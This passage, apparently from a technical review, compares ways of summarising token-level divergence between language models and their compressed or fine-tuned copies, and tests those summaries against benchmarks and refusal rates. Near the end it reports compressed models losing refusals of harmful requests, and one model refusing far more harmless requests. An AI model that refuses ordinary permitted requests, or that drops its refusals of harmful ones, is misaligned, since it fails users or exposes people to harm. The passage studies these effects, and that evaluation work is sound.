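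They also prove a limit in the other direction. The number of divergent tokens is at most the changed model's total negative log-probability for the reference model's greedy response, divided by log 2. This is because a token that is not the changed model's top choice has probability at most ½, so it adds at least log 2 to the total. A high total does not imply many divergent tokens, since two identical models that both spread their probability over many tokens have a high total and no divergent tokens.

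The table shows some of their results for Llama-2-7B. In two of the copies, only 150 of the model's components are converted to 8 bits, chosen by perplexity in one copy and by the first divergent token in the other.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Mean tokens before first divergence | Perplexity | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.472 | 50.79 |
| 8 bits, all components | 36.1 | 5.505 | 50.81 |
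| 8 bits, 150 components chosen by perplexity | 46.3 | 5.500 | 50.72 |
| 8 bits, 150 components chosen by first divergence | 71.7 | 5.489 | 50.75 |
| 4 bits, all components | 11.1 | 5.665 | 48.34 |

The measure clearly separates the three 8-bit copies, whose benchmark scores are all within 0.1 points of the original's, so it is evidently more sensitive than the benchmarks. It is less clear whether the extra sensitivity is useful, since two responses can diverge over a synonym and still reach the same answer. The 4-bit copy, which diverges from the original soonest, is also the only one here with a noticeably lower score.

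The measure has an obvious weakness when applied to refusals. Under greedy decoding, change A gives a value of zero because the first token changes, but replacing "Sure" with "Certainly" as the top token also gives zero. If a refusing first token becomes much less likely but remains the top token, the measure may not detect the change. Deiseroth and colleagues left other sampling methods and the preservation of safety training to future work.

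### Agreement and acceptance

Helcig and colleagues used the same one-pass procedure on their 5.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B. The original model wrote greedy responses to 15 prompts, including programming tasks, derivations, essays and everyday questions. The copy's top token differed from the original's at 124 of the 6,531 positions, or 1.9 percent. The number of differences per response ranged from 1 in a 268-token cookie recipe to 20 in a 512-token explanation of mRNA vaccines.

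Every response contained at least one such token, so the copy would not have reproduced any of the 15 exactly. If the 124 tokens were spread at random, the first would come after about 52 tokens on average.

The researchers describe all of the differences as minor variations in style that leave the facts unchanged. But they did not let the copy continue from its own choices, so the test shows only that each replacement looks harmless in its context. In the swapping experiments, replacements that looked just as harmless collectively changed a model's accuracy. The researchers also found that the differences were spread evenly over the responses and concluded that errors do not compound. Teacher forcing supports this conclusion only partly, because it shows that the copy's predictions do not get worse as the text gets longer but prevents the copy from continuing from its own errors, which is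 the main way errors compound in free generation.

Their main measure, the *Expected Acceptance Rate* (EAR), is essentially the overlap from the second section (1 minus total variation), averaged over positions:

EAR = average over positions of Σ min( P(v), Q(v) ), summed over the original model's ten most likely tokens v

The name comes from speculative decoding, where the overlap is the probability that a large model accepts a token drafted by a small one.

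Helcig and colleagues prefer EAR to KL divergence partly because Pinsker's inequality gives only a loose lower bound on EAR for a given KL divergence. For the 5.6-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a mean KL divergence of 0.004 implies an average overlap of at least 0.955, while the measured EAR was 0.994. For a 4-bit copy made with another method, QTIP, a mean of 0.0172 implies at least 0.907, while the measured value was 0.952. Li and colleagues make a similar point about sudden changes in a few tokens' probabilities, and suggest computing total variation alongside KL divergence when the full distributions are available.

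EAR dilutes the effect of a single decisive token, as the mean KL divergence does. In change A, the overlap at the first token is 0.10, but this lowers the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.0009.

The level of agreement between texts is also a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the reference model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50, and the changed model assigns them 0.51 and 0.49. The overlap is 0.99 at every position, so, as in the second section, the responses are identical at most 37 percent of the time. But the whole-response KL divergence is 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the frequency of any behavior can change by at most 10 percentage points.

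## Weighting or selecting tokens before summarising

An ordinary mean counts a comma as much as the token that settles whether a model refuses. A weighted mean can count some tokens more than others:

weighted mean = (w₁d₁ + … + w_Td_T) / (w₁ + … + w_T)

Here dₜ is the divergence at token t and wₜ is its weight. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, and weights of 1 and 0 give the mean over the tokens weighted 1.

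The ideal weight would be the difference in refusal rates after the two possible tokens (the second factor in the first section's formula), but measuring it requires sampling many continuations at every position. The methods below replace it with something easier to compute. Most come from research on training, so there is little evidence on how well they work for comparing finished models.

### Position in the response

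An early difference between two models changes the context for every later token. Mao and colleagues' error bound for reinforcement learning therefore multiplies the divergence at token t by a factor proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Their training method, CPPO (Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization), uses a milder version of this weighting.

CPPO starts from the total variation Dₜ at each token between the model that wrote the response and the model in training. The weight falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last:

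wₜ = 1 − 0.2 · (t − 1)/(T − 1)

Each token then has to meet two conditions:

- position-weighted limit: wₜDₜ ≤ δ
- cumulative budget: w₁D₁ + … + wₜDₜ ≤ δ + δ_b · (w₁ + … + wₜ₋₁)

With δ = 0.15, the first condition allows a total variation of 0.15 at the first token and 0.1875 at the last. The second keeps the running average near or below δ_b. If a token fails either condition, training ignores any update that would move its probability further from the original value. Training always applies updates in the other direction.

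For example, suppose δ_b is 0.015 and every token has a total variation of 0.03, a fifth of the limit. The weights are close to 1 at the start of a long response, so each token uses up about 0.015 more than the budget adds. The remaining allowance falls from 0.15 at the first token to 0.03 at the ninth and 0.015 at the tenth, where CPPO starts to block updates.

On four Qwen3 models, CPPO's best accuracy in mathematics competitions was 1.9 to 5.6 points higher than that of a method with the same δ at every position and no budget. On Qwen3-1.7B, each condition also helped on its own. Accuracy was lower when Mao and colleagues randomly shuffled the position-dependent limits within each response, which suggests that it matters which positions have the strict limits.

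The theory is less convincing. With the values above, the bound is eight times tighter than with a uniform limit, but it still allows an error of about 360,000 for an 8,000-token response, when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

For an auditor, such weights do little to reduce dilution. In change A, CPPO's weights raise the first token's contribution to the mean from 0.00265 to 0.0029 nats, and weights proportional to T − t raise it to 0.0053. Steeper weights would help more with refusals that begin at the first token, but they would underweight a decision that a reasoning model makes hundreds of tokens later.

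Another possible summary, based on the budget, is the largest average divergence over the first n tokens of the response, for any n. For change A this is 2.65, the same as the maximum, because the large divergence is at the first token. If it were at token 500 instead, the summary would be only 0.0063.

### Disagreement relative to uncertainty

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* uses the score mentioned in the first section, where H₁ and H₂ are the two models' entropies:

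score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

The inputs are responses that one model wrote to real users' prompts, along with both models' probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The output is a ranked list of positions. Another language model then reads short continuations from the top positions and describes how the two models differ.

The two Gemini versions differed almost only in formatting and minor wording at the top positions (see the first section). For example, when asked for an anniversary message, the preview version used Markdown headings in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used bold text in all 20.

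The formula may be partly responsible. The table compares three changes, assuming that there are only two possible tokens.

| Change in a token's probability | KL divergence | Summed entropies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting token, 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 40.2 |
| Refusing token, 0.95 to 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 6.7 |
| Refusing token, 0.50 to 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

The formatting change has 1.7 times the KL divergence of the large drop in refusals but six times its score. It has more than 200 times the score of the smaller drop, even though that drop, of 30 percentage points, would be serious. Models often follow their formatting habits with near certainty, so these habits are likely to dominate the top of the list.

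There may also have been little else to find. Two other methods in the paper, which compared whole responses, also found mainly differences in formatting and style. For instance, the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7 percent in the stable version to 13.9 percent in the preview. All the published examples of the score come from this pair of models, so it is unclear whether the score would reveal a behavior known to be present.

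### The meaning of the tokens

*EOPSA* selects tokens by what they mean. It trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is the original model with an added instruction that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. At each position of the student's response, a program looks up both models' most likely tokens in prepared word lists and assigns the first class that fits:

1. *Consistent*: both models have the same top token.
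2. *Pivot*: the teacher's token is a turning word, such as "but" or "wait", and the student's is not.
3. *Risk*: either token is a word such as "illegal" or "refuse".
4. *Intent*: the student's token belongs to carrying out the task, such as "create", and the teacher's to weighing it up, such as "consider".
5. *Function*: both tokens are function words or punctuation.
6. *Other*: everything else.

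Training uses only tokens in the safety-critical classes, which are pivot, risk and intent. To build the token lists, a language model sorted pairs of top tokens into classes using written definitions. The pairs came from the 16 positions with the highest KL divergence in each response from a separate set.

Three people labelled 600 further positions using the same definitions. For 95.1 percent of these positions, the program agreed with the majority on whether the position was safety-critical. This shows that the program applies the definitions consistently, but the annotators did not test whether the tokens affect what the model does.

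The safety-critical share of the divergence depends heavily on which tokens are counted. The earlier figures, which put safety-critical tokens at 29.0 percent of tokens and 48.3 percent of KL divergence, cover only the positions with the highest divergence. These are about 8 percent of all positions and hold 80 percent of the total divergence. Over whole responses during training, safety-critical tokens held 7.3 percent of the KL divergence on average, much less than the 39 percent the earlier figures would imply (48.3 percent of 80 percent). Part of the gap may be because the student learns these tokens during training, but the paper does not explain it. Whatever the cause, an unweighted sum could consist almost entirely of stylistic differences.

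The next table shows how the selection affected Qwen3-1.7B. Safety is the average share of harmful requests that the model handled safely in four tests, and reasoning is the average score in mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | Tokens used per response | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | 62.8% |
| All tokens | 654 | 83.5% | 60.5% |
| Safety-critical tokens | 8.8 | 89.2% | 61.2% |
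| Safety-critical tokens, adaptive response length | 7.4 | 91.2% | 61.7% |

Selection improved safety by 5.7 points while using about 1 percent as many tokens. The gain in reasoning is less certain, because scores on the individual tests typically varied by one to four points between runs.

In a second experiment, which used about 2 percent of tokens each time, choosing tokens by KL divergence worked better than choosing them at random, but choosing them by meaning worked best. Safety was 80.4 percent with random tokens, 85.3 percent with the tokens of highest KL divergence and 90.0 percent with tokens chosen by meaning.

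The most revealing test trained the model on one class at a time.

| Class | Label | Tokens per response | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | safety-critical | 0.45 | 89.3% |
| Risk | safety-critical | 1.14 | 83.9% |
| Consistent | neutral | 115 | 79.3% |
| Other | neutral | 7.13 | 79.1% |
| Pivot | safety-critical | 0.33 | 78.0% |
| Function | neutral | 1.79 | 75.6% |

Training on function words and punctuation alone raised safety from 54.4 to 75.6 percent, nearly as much as training on pivot tokens, so "neutral" tokens can carry safety-relevant information. At each position, the student learns from most of the teacher's distribution, which may include refusing words ranked below the top token, and training at any position changes weights that the model uses everywhere. In the masking experiments too, function words and punctuation were among the tokens that passed on a teacher's attitude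 to harm. Training on the safety-critical classes, though, improved safety far more per token.

The first rule is a particular problem for auditing. Suppose the most likely first token in both models is the "I" that begins a refusal, but its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The KL divergence is 0.41 nats and the refusal rate could drop by 40 points, yet the rule treats the position as consistent and gives it zero weight.

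### A short list of vocabulary entries

Selection can also apply to the entries within each distribution. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to refuse harmful requests from a copy of itself that the researchers steer toward refusing everything. Only 50 vocabulary entries count in the comparison. The selection has four steps:

1. The steered copy responds to 160 harmless instructions, eight times each, and the program keeps the first five or seven tokens.
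2. At every position, the program computes log(p_steered(v)/p_original(v)) for each token v in the vocabulary.
3. The 200 tokens with the highest values each get one vote.
4. The 50 tokens with the most votes across all positions form the list.

Voting prevents a few extreme ratios from determining the list. Training then minimises a sum of the form Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/p_steered(v)), where p is the student's distribution and v runs over only the 50 listed tokens.

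Training on 100 harmful requests reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses in safety tests from 4.6 to 1.5 percent and barely changed its average score on general tests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. Restricting the comparison to the list helped preserve other abilities, as the average score in mathematics and coding was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower with the full vocabulary, depending on the model.

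The list depends strongly on the text used to build it. When Li and colleagues used responses from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of the steered copy, line breaks dominated the list. After training on that list, the model's rate of harmful responses on one test rose from 1 to 75 percent. The list also depends on how much of each response is used. Using only the first token produced opening words such as "I" and "Sorry", while using seven tokens added words such as "illegal" and "harmful". This fits the earlier finding that the first few tokens of a refusal mostly establish that the model is refusing.

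The restricted sum would make a poor summary because it can be negative, so it is not a distance. If the refusing token in change A is the only one on the list, the sum is 0.05 · log(0.05/0.95) = −0.15, which is lower than the 0 for two identical models. An auditor could avoid this by combining all unlisted tokens into one and computing an ordinary KL divergence.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

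Perplexity, like the ordinary mean, weights all tokens equally. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that this hides a model's ability to use distant information in long documents, because most tokens are easy to predict from the last few words.

They select *key tokens* with an intervention on the context. A separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. A token is key if it passes two thresholds:

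- log P(token given all the text) − log P(token given the short stretch) > α
- log P(token given all the text) > β

The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the whole text. *LongPPL* is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

In a retrieval task where the researchers knew which tokens contained the answer, the first quantity alone distinguished answer tokens from others with 85.6 percent accuracy, and both together with 98.2 percent. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens depended strongly on distant text. Across models, LongPPL on these reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a long-context benchmark, while ordinary perplexity had almost none. (The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better.)

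This is good evidence that a small selection of tokens can show differences that an overall average hides. The evaluator chooses the tokens, so every model is also tested on the same ones. To adapt the method to safety, an auditor could remove the safety instructions from a prompt, rather than the distant text, and find the tokens whose probabilities change most. The auditor could then average the divergence between the reference model and the changed model over those tokens.

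The selection can be less useful for other purposes. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model on 14 styles of worked solution and tested which measures predicted the resulting accuracy. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. The solutions were short, so a correction for long contexts was of little use.

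Averages over only a few selected tokens are also noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL was unstable for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, sometimes rising to extreme values, and therefore skips those texts. An auditor looking for a single decisive token could not safely skip responses with very few selected tokens, because those might be the ones that matter.

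### Behaviors that the weights leave out

Weights designed for one behavior can hide a change in another. If fine-tuning makes a model insert a security flaw into the programs it writes, weights based on lists of refusal and harm-related words would be zero for the decisive token in the code. A filter that keeps 2 percent of tokens, selected independently of the new behavior, has a 2 percent chance of keeping any given decisive token.

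*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* gives an example of an unexpected behavior that is easy to miss. Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman, which showed when it was asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, both methods that compare whole responses missed this and instead reported shorter, more repetitive answers. Only 57 of the prompts were well suited to bring out the assumption. Even on those, the original and fine-tuned models each made it in under 7 percent of responses, with no significant difference between them. Per-token divergence might have registered a shift too small to show in the responses, but a filter that kept only words about harm would probably have discarded it.

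Selection also removes the bounds on behavior that whole-response divergence provides, because a weighted sum that gives some tokens zero weight doesn't limit the full sum of KL divergences. In CPPO, every weight is between 0.8 and 1, so the full sum is at most 1.25 times the weighted sum and the bounds still hold with that correction. Auditors who exclude tokens can keep the bounds by reporting the divergence of the selected and excluded tokens separately, since the two add up to the total. A large excluded part would be a reason to look further.

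Labels such as "key" and "safety-critical" also need a causal check. Token swapping could test whether inserting the reference model's tokens restores more refusals at the selected positions than at unselected positions with similar divergence. *EOPSA* and *SafeSteer* instead tested which tokens are useful to train on. Their results support the selections for training, but a token can be useful in training without deciding any particular response.

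## Tests of each summary against measured behavior

Arithmetic shows what each summary can miss, but not how often it does, because that depends on how real changes are spread over tokens. Researchers have therefore compared the summaries with models' measured behavior. Some use benchmark scores, and others count flips, which are prompts where the changed model's outcome differs from the reference model's.

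### Flips that cancel out

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of compression damage. A flip occurs when a compressed model's answer to a question changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. A change from one wrong answer to another does not count. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

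The gains and losses nearly cancel because models' wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead in probability over the next option, so a small disturbance changes them more often. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. For Llama-2-70B on the knowledge test MMLU, the average gap in probability between the best and second-best option was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of this model's correct answers and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones.

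Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, 30 correct answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of the 53 change to the correct option, the model gains about 18 correct answers. Accuracy then drops by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third usually change to the correct option, which makes the drop in accuracy even smaller.

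Mean KL divergence, measured on the tokens of the answer options, tracked these flips closely on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Compressed models with more flips also scored lower in a test of open-ended conversation, even though their accuracy on multiple-choice questions was close to the original model's.

### From divergence to changed tokens

An answer can flip only if the model writes a different token somewhere. Felicio measured this intermediate step by counting divergence tokens under teacher forcing in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of divergence tokens was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95 percent of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.02 suggests that about 2 percent of positions have a new top token. In a preregistered test, the ratio stayed within the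 predicted range for 37 of 38 further copies, though on code it fell below 1 for two models.

The number of changed tokens is proportional to the square root of the mean KL divergence. If compression shifts the model's scores for each token by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². Cutting the mean KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. This relationship held for mean KL divergences up to about 0.25 nats.

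The conversion from mean KL divergence to changed tokens also varied fourfold between model-text pairs, largely because the averaging comes before the square root. In a text of 25 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.01 at every token gives an average square root of 0.1. A divergence of 0.25 at one token and zero at the rest gives the same mean but an average square root of only 0.02, so it should change about a fifth as many tokens. Consistent with this, the same mean KL corresponded to fewer changed tokens on school mathematics, where a few tokens carry most of the divergence, than on Wikipedia text.

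Mean KL values from different models or texts are therefore hard to compare. Felicio took pairs of compression methods measured on different models and texts, and kept those whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. The method with the lower mean KL had changed more tokens in 11 percent of these pairs, while the method with the lower total variation had done so in 1 percent. But even an exact count of changed tokens does not predict accuracy, as the two pruned copies of Gemma in the first section showed.

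### Four summaries against benchmark scores

Nikolić and colleagues tested several summaries against benchmark scores. They used 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general mixture-of-experts model, and 41 copies of Devstral-Small-2-24B, which specialises in code. The copies ranged from about 2 bits per weight to 6 for Qwen and nearly 10 for Devstral. Each copy took tests of coding, instruction following, tool use and mathematics, and its overall score was the plain average. (Devstral's average also included MMLU. Qwen's left it out because even the original model ignored the required answer format.)

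The table shows the rank correlation of each summary with the overall score. A value of −1 would mean that higher divergence always goes with a lower score. The "close" columns cover only the copies nearest to the original, 17 for Qwen and 16 for Devstral.

| Summary | Qwen, all | Qwen, close | Devstral, all | Devstral, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Median KL | −0.69 | 0.03 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
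| 90th percentile | −0.71 | 0.01 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 99th percentile | −0.75 | −0.11 | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| Mean KL on responses only, top 60 tokens | −0.73 | −0.03 | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| Share of positions with the same top token | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Every summary correlates with the score across the full range of copies, but none correlates significantly among the close copies alone. The full-range correlations come mostly from badly damaged copies. Outside the close group, the mean's correlation with the score was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. Nikolić and colleagues call the region near the original the *silent zone* and recommend using divergence to reject damaged copies, not to rank good ones.

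Helcig and colleagues found a similar pattern by adding increasing amounts of noise to six models. All six kept their original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, then got worse as the divergence rose. Performance on mathematics and code declined sooner than performance on retrieving facts from long documents.

### How much the silent zone proves

The boundary of the silent zone is a mean KL of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Nikolić and colleagues chose these values so that the correlation below them would not be significant, so the lack of significance is not independent evidence. As a check, they redefined the zone as all copies that kept at least 99 percent of the original's score. The correlations were again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting copies by score leaves a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation with them. When the researchers relaxed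 the limit to a loss of 2 percent for Devstral and 2.5 percent for Qwen, the correlations became significant, at −0.41 and −0.55.

The samples are also small. With 17 copies, a correlation must reach about 0.48 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval for Qwen's correlation of 0.00 runs from −0.53 to 0.54, so the test could have missed a moderately useful signal.

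All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that published 10 of the 28 Qwen copies. Two of these 10 are in the silent zone, where they have the two highest KL divergences, and one of them has the best score of all. In the published scores, leaving out these two copies changes the correlation from 0.00 to about −0.26, with 15 copies remaining. The correlation is still not significant, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on these two copies.

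The rounding errors described in the first section can also reverse the ranking of two copies that are very close to the original. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, PyTorch's official function understated the mean KL divergence of two 8-bit copies by 19.0 and 4.4 percent. If the true means were 0.0011 and 0.0010 nats, errors of that size would give 0.00089 and 0.00096, making the first copy look closer to the original. Nikolić and colleagues used llama.cpp, so this PyTorch fault does not explain their result.

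The experiment provides little evidence about which summary is best. The correlations in each column are so similar that the four KL summaries probably rank the copies in nearly the same order. Compression disturbs the whole model, so the typical divergence and the tail tend to rise together. An experiment that could distinguish the summaries would need model changes that they rank differently, like changes A and B in the first section. The 14 measures in this experiment also did not include the maximum or a sum over each response.

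### Volume and direction

To explain the silent zone, Nikolić and colleagues split the change in a score into two parts. The *volume* is the number of flips. The *direction*, f, is the share of flips that are improvements, meaning that the compressed model is right where the original is wrong. With N prompts,

new score = old score + volume · (2f − 1) / N

The formula holds because there are volume · f improvements and volume · (1 − f) regressions, and the score changes by their difference divided by N.

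When 40 outcomes flip on a test of 500 prompts, the change in score depends on how many of the flips are improvements. If half are, there are 20 in each direction and the score stays the same. If only a quarter are, there are 10 improvements and 30 regressions, so the score falls by 20 out of 500, or 4 percentage points, even though the volume of flips is still 40.

The next table shows how mean KL correlated with each part over all the benchmarks together.

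| | Qwen, close | Qwen, all | Devstral, close | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Direction | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

Among the close copies, mean KL shows how many outcomes changed but poorly predicts whether the changes helped. Among badly damaged copies, most changes are harmful, so copies with many changes also score low. This fits the high correlation between KL and flips that Dutta and colleagues found.

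Chance could explain much of the summaries' failure to predict score differences. If each of the 40 flips in the example were equally likely to go either way, the score would vary by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation) without any difference in underlying quality. The average scores of the 17 close Qwen copies span only 2.4 points. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise, but some of the differences that the summaries failed to predict may still be due to chance.

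Direction may also depend on the task. In the silent zone, KL still correlated significantly (−0.51) with Qwen's score on visual mathematics problems when the model reasoned at length first. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that small deviations can compound through a mathematical solution, whereas many programs can satisfy the same specification. This is plausible, but about one of the 16 correlations in the silent zone would be significant by chance.

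Measuring KL on the test prompts themselves did not help much. For five Qwen copies, the typical KL divergence was only 8 to 22 percent higher on programming problems that a copy failed than on those it solved. The researchers then compared one ByteShape copy with each of five others on the problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, the ByteShape copy had two to eight times the mean KL of the others on Wikipedia text. If it also had the higher KL on most programming problems, choosing the copy with the lower KL usually meant choosing the other copy, and the result mainly reflects the ByteShape copy solving slightly more of the disputed problems.

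### When the median does better than the tail

The case for tail summaries is that a decisive token may have a very large divergence. However, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, found that rare large values can make a summary less informative about quality. They measured *token loss* rather than divergence. (CE stands for cross-entropy, another name for this loss.)

The loss at a token is −log q, where q is the probability a model gave to the next token in the text. Divergence instead compares two models' full distributions. If a story continues with an unusual name to which both models give a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats for each, but the divergence is zero if they also give every other possible next token the same probability. If the reference model wrote the text, the changed model's mean loss exceeds the reference model's by the mean KL divergence,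 apart from sampling error. No such relation holds for medians or percentiles, so the results for loss are only indirect evidence about divergence.

In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 invented facts and tested it on 1,200 new phrasings of the questions after each of 12 passes through the training data. The table shows the correlation between each summary of the loss and the share of wrong answers. A useful summary should have a correlation near 1.

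| Summary of token loss | Correlation, most likely answer | Correlation, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 90th percentile | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 95th percentile | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 99th percentile | −0.09 | −0.25 |

After the fourth pass, the mean loss rose by 60 percent, while accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The rise came from the tail, where most of the 20 largest losses were on fill-in-the-blank phrasings. For example, after "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats", the model assigned a higher probability to a question mark than to the answer. It answered correctly when asked about the same facts in other phrasings, so the 99th percentile mostly reflected an odd format rather than the model's ability to recall the facts.

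The median was still a poor guide to which version to keep. It kept falling after accuracy peaked, so choosing by the median would keep the last pass, which had 84.8 percent accuracy. Choosing by the mean or the 95th percentile would keep the fourth pass, which was the most accurate at 87.7 percent. The correlations also come from 12 points in one training run. The median's high correlation is probably due largely to the first few passes, when both the median loss and the error rate fell sharply.

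The second experiment gives stronger evidence for the median. A small model trained on children's stories taught students of the same size. Each student learned from either the teacher's full distribution or only its 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 of each student's story continuations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
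| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean and tail but the best rating. Its lead over the full-distribution student was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not. Across 15 checkpoints of these five models, the rating had a correlation of −0.94 with the median loss but only −0.22 with the mean. Across 18 checkpoints trained without a teacher, the median and mean each had a correlation of −0.98 with the rating.

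A likely reason is that the judge rates only the stories a student writes. A student trained on five tokens per position learns to avoid unusual words. Its loss is high when real stories contain them, but the judge does not notice that they are missing from the student's own stories. The result would probably be different for behavior that depends on rare tokens, and Guo and colleagues expect rare-token accuracy to need a summary sensitive to the tail.

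One recommendation is to report the mean, the median and the 95th percentile together and check whether they rank models the same way. The mean and median agreed on the order of 96 percent of pairs of checkpoints trained without a teacher, but only 51 percent of pairs in the teacher-student group. The same check would work for divergence. If several summaries put a set of changed models in the same order, the choice among them matters little for ranking that set.

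### Whether the tokens with large divergence matter

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* gives some evidence for looking at the tail. Words with high average divergence, such as "Wait" and "But", were linked to a failure in which the model reaches the right answer while reasoning and then abandons it. On 500 mathematics problems, this happened in 19 of the 72 errors made by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and in 139 of the 265 made by its 3-bit copy.

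To test the connection, the researchers lowered the scores of 50 words that express hesitation or redirection at every step. They chose the words for their meaning, though many also had high divergence. On average across tests and compression methods, this shortened the smallest model's reasoning by 12 to 23 percent and kept or improved its accuracy. In the 3-bit copy, it reduced the number of right answers the model abandoned by up to 58 percent. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens made almost no difference.

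The second control shows that divergence still does not measure a token's importance. Penalising the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence, mostly mathematical symbols and formatting, lengthened the reasoning by up to 41 percent and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percent, even though compression had left their probabilities nearly unchanged. Large divergences were also concentrated where the original model was unsure, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between a position's KL divergence and the original model's entropy. A tail summary may therefore reflect how many uncertain positions a text contains as well as how much the model has changed.

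### Refusals and perplexity

For refusals, the most detailed comparison uses perplexity instead of KL divergence. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, studied 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compressed only the cache of intermediate results, not the weights. Each model then responded to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test, always generating the most likely token, and an automatic classifier labeled the responses as refusals or compliance.

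The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. For some of the models, the table compares this share with the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model and cache | Change in perplexity | Refusals that became compliance | Refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | +3% | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 8-bit | +6% | 0.2% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
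| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | +10% | 10.6% | 72.7% → 72.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | +52% | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 4.8 times | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 times | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% |

The rise in perplexity was a poor guide to the loss of refusals. Mistral's perplexity rose by 3 percent and the model lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while LLaMA's rose almost fivefold and that model lost 1.7 percent. Classifier error is unlikely to explain the difference, since human labels on a sample of responses gave a loss of 15.5 percent for Mistral.

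The last column changes how to interpret the Mistral result. The model originally refused 328 of the 520 requests. With the compressed cache it complied with 50 of these but still refused 322 requests in total, so it must have refused about 44 that it had previously answered. In the terms of Nikolić and colleagues, the volume is 94 flips, 47 percent of them toward refusal, for a net loss of 6 refusals, or 1.2 points. Mixtral's flips cancel exactly, with about 40 in each direction. Compression at this level made these two models less predictable but not much more compliant overall. This is still a safety problem, because Mistral now answers 50 requests it used to refuse, but comparing only refusal rates would barely reveal it.

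LLaMA may have kept its refusals at 3 bits partly because it was refusing more requests in general. It refused 30.4 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 7.6 percent. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, 12.0 percent of its refusals became compliance, even though its overall refusal rate rose.

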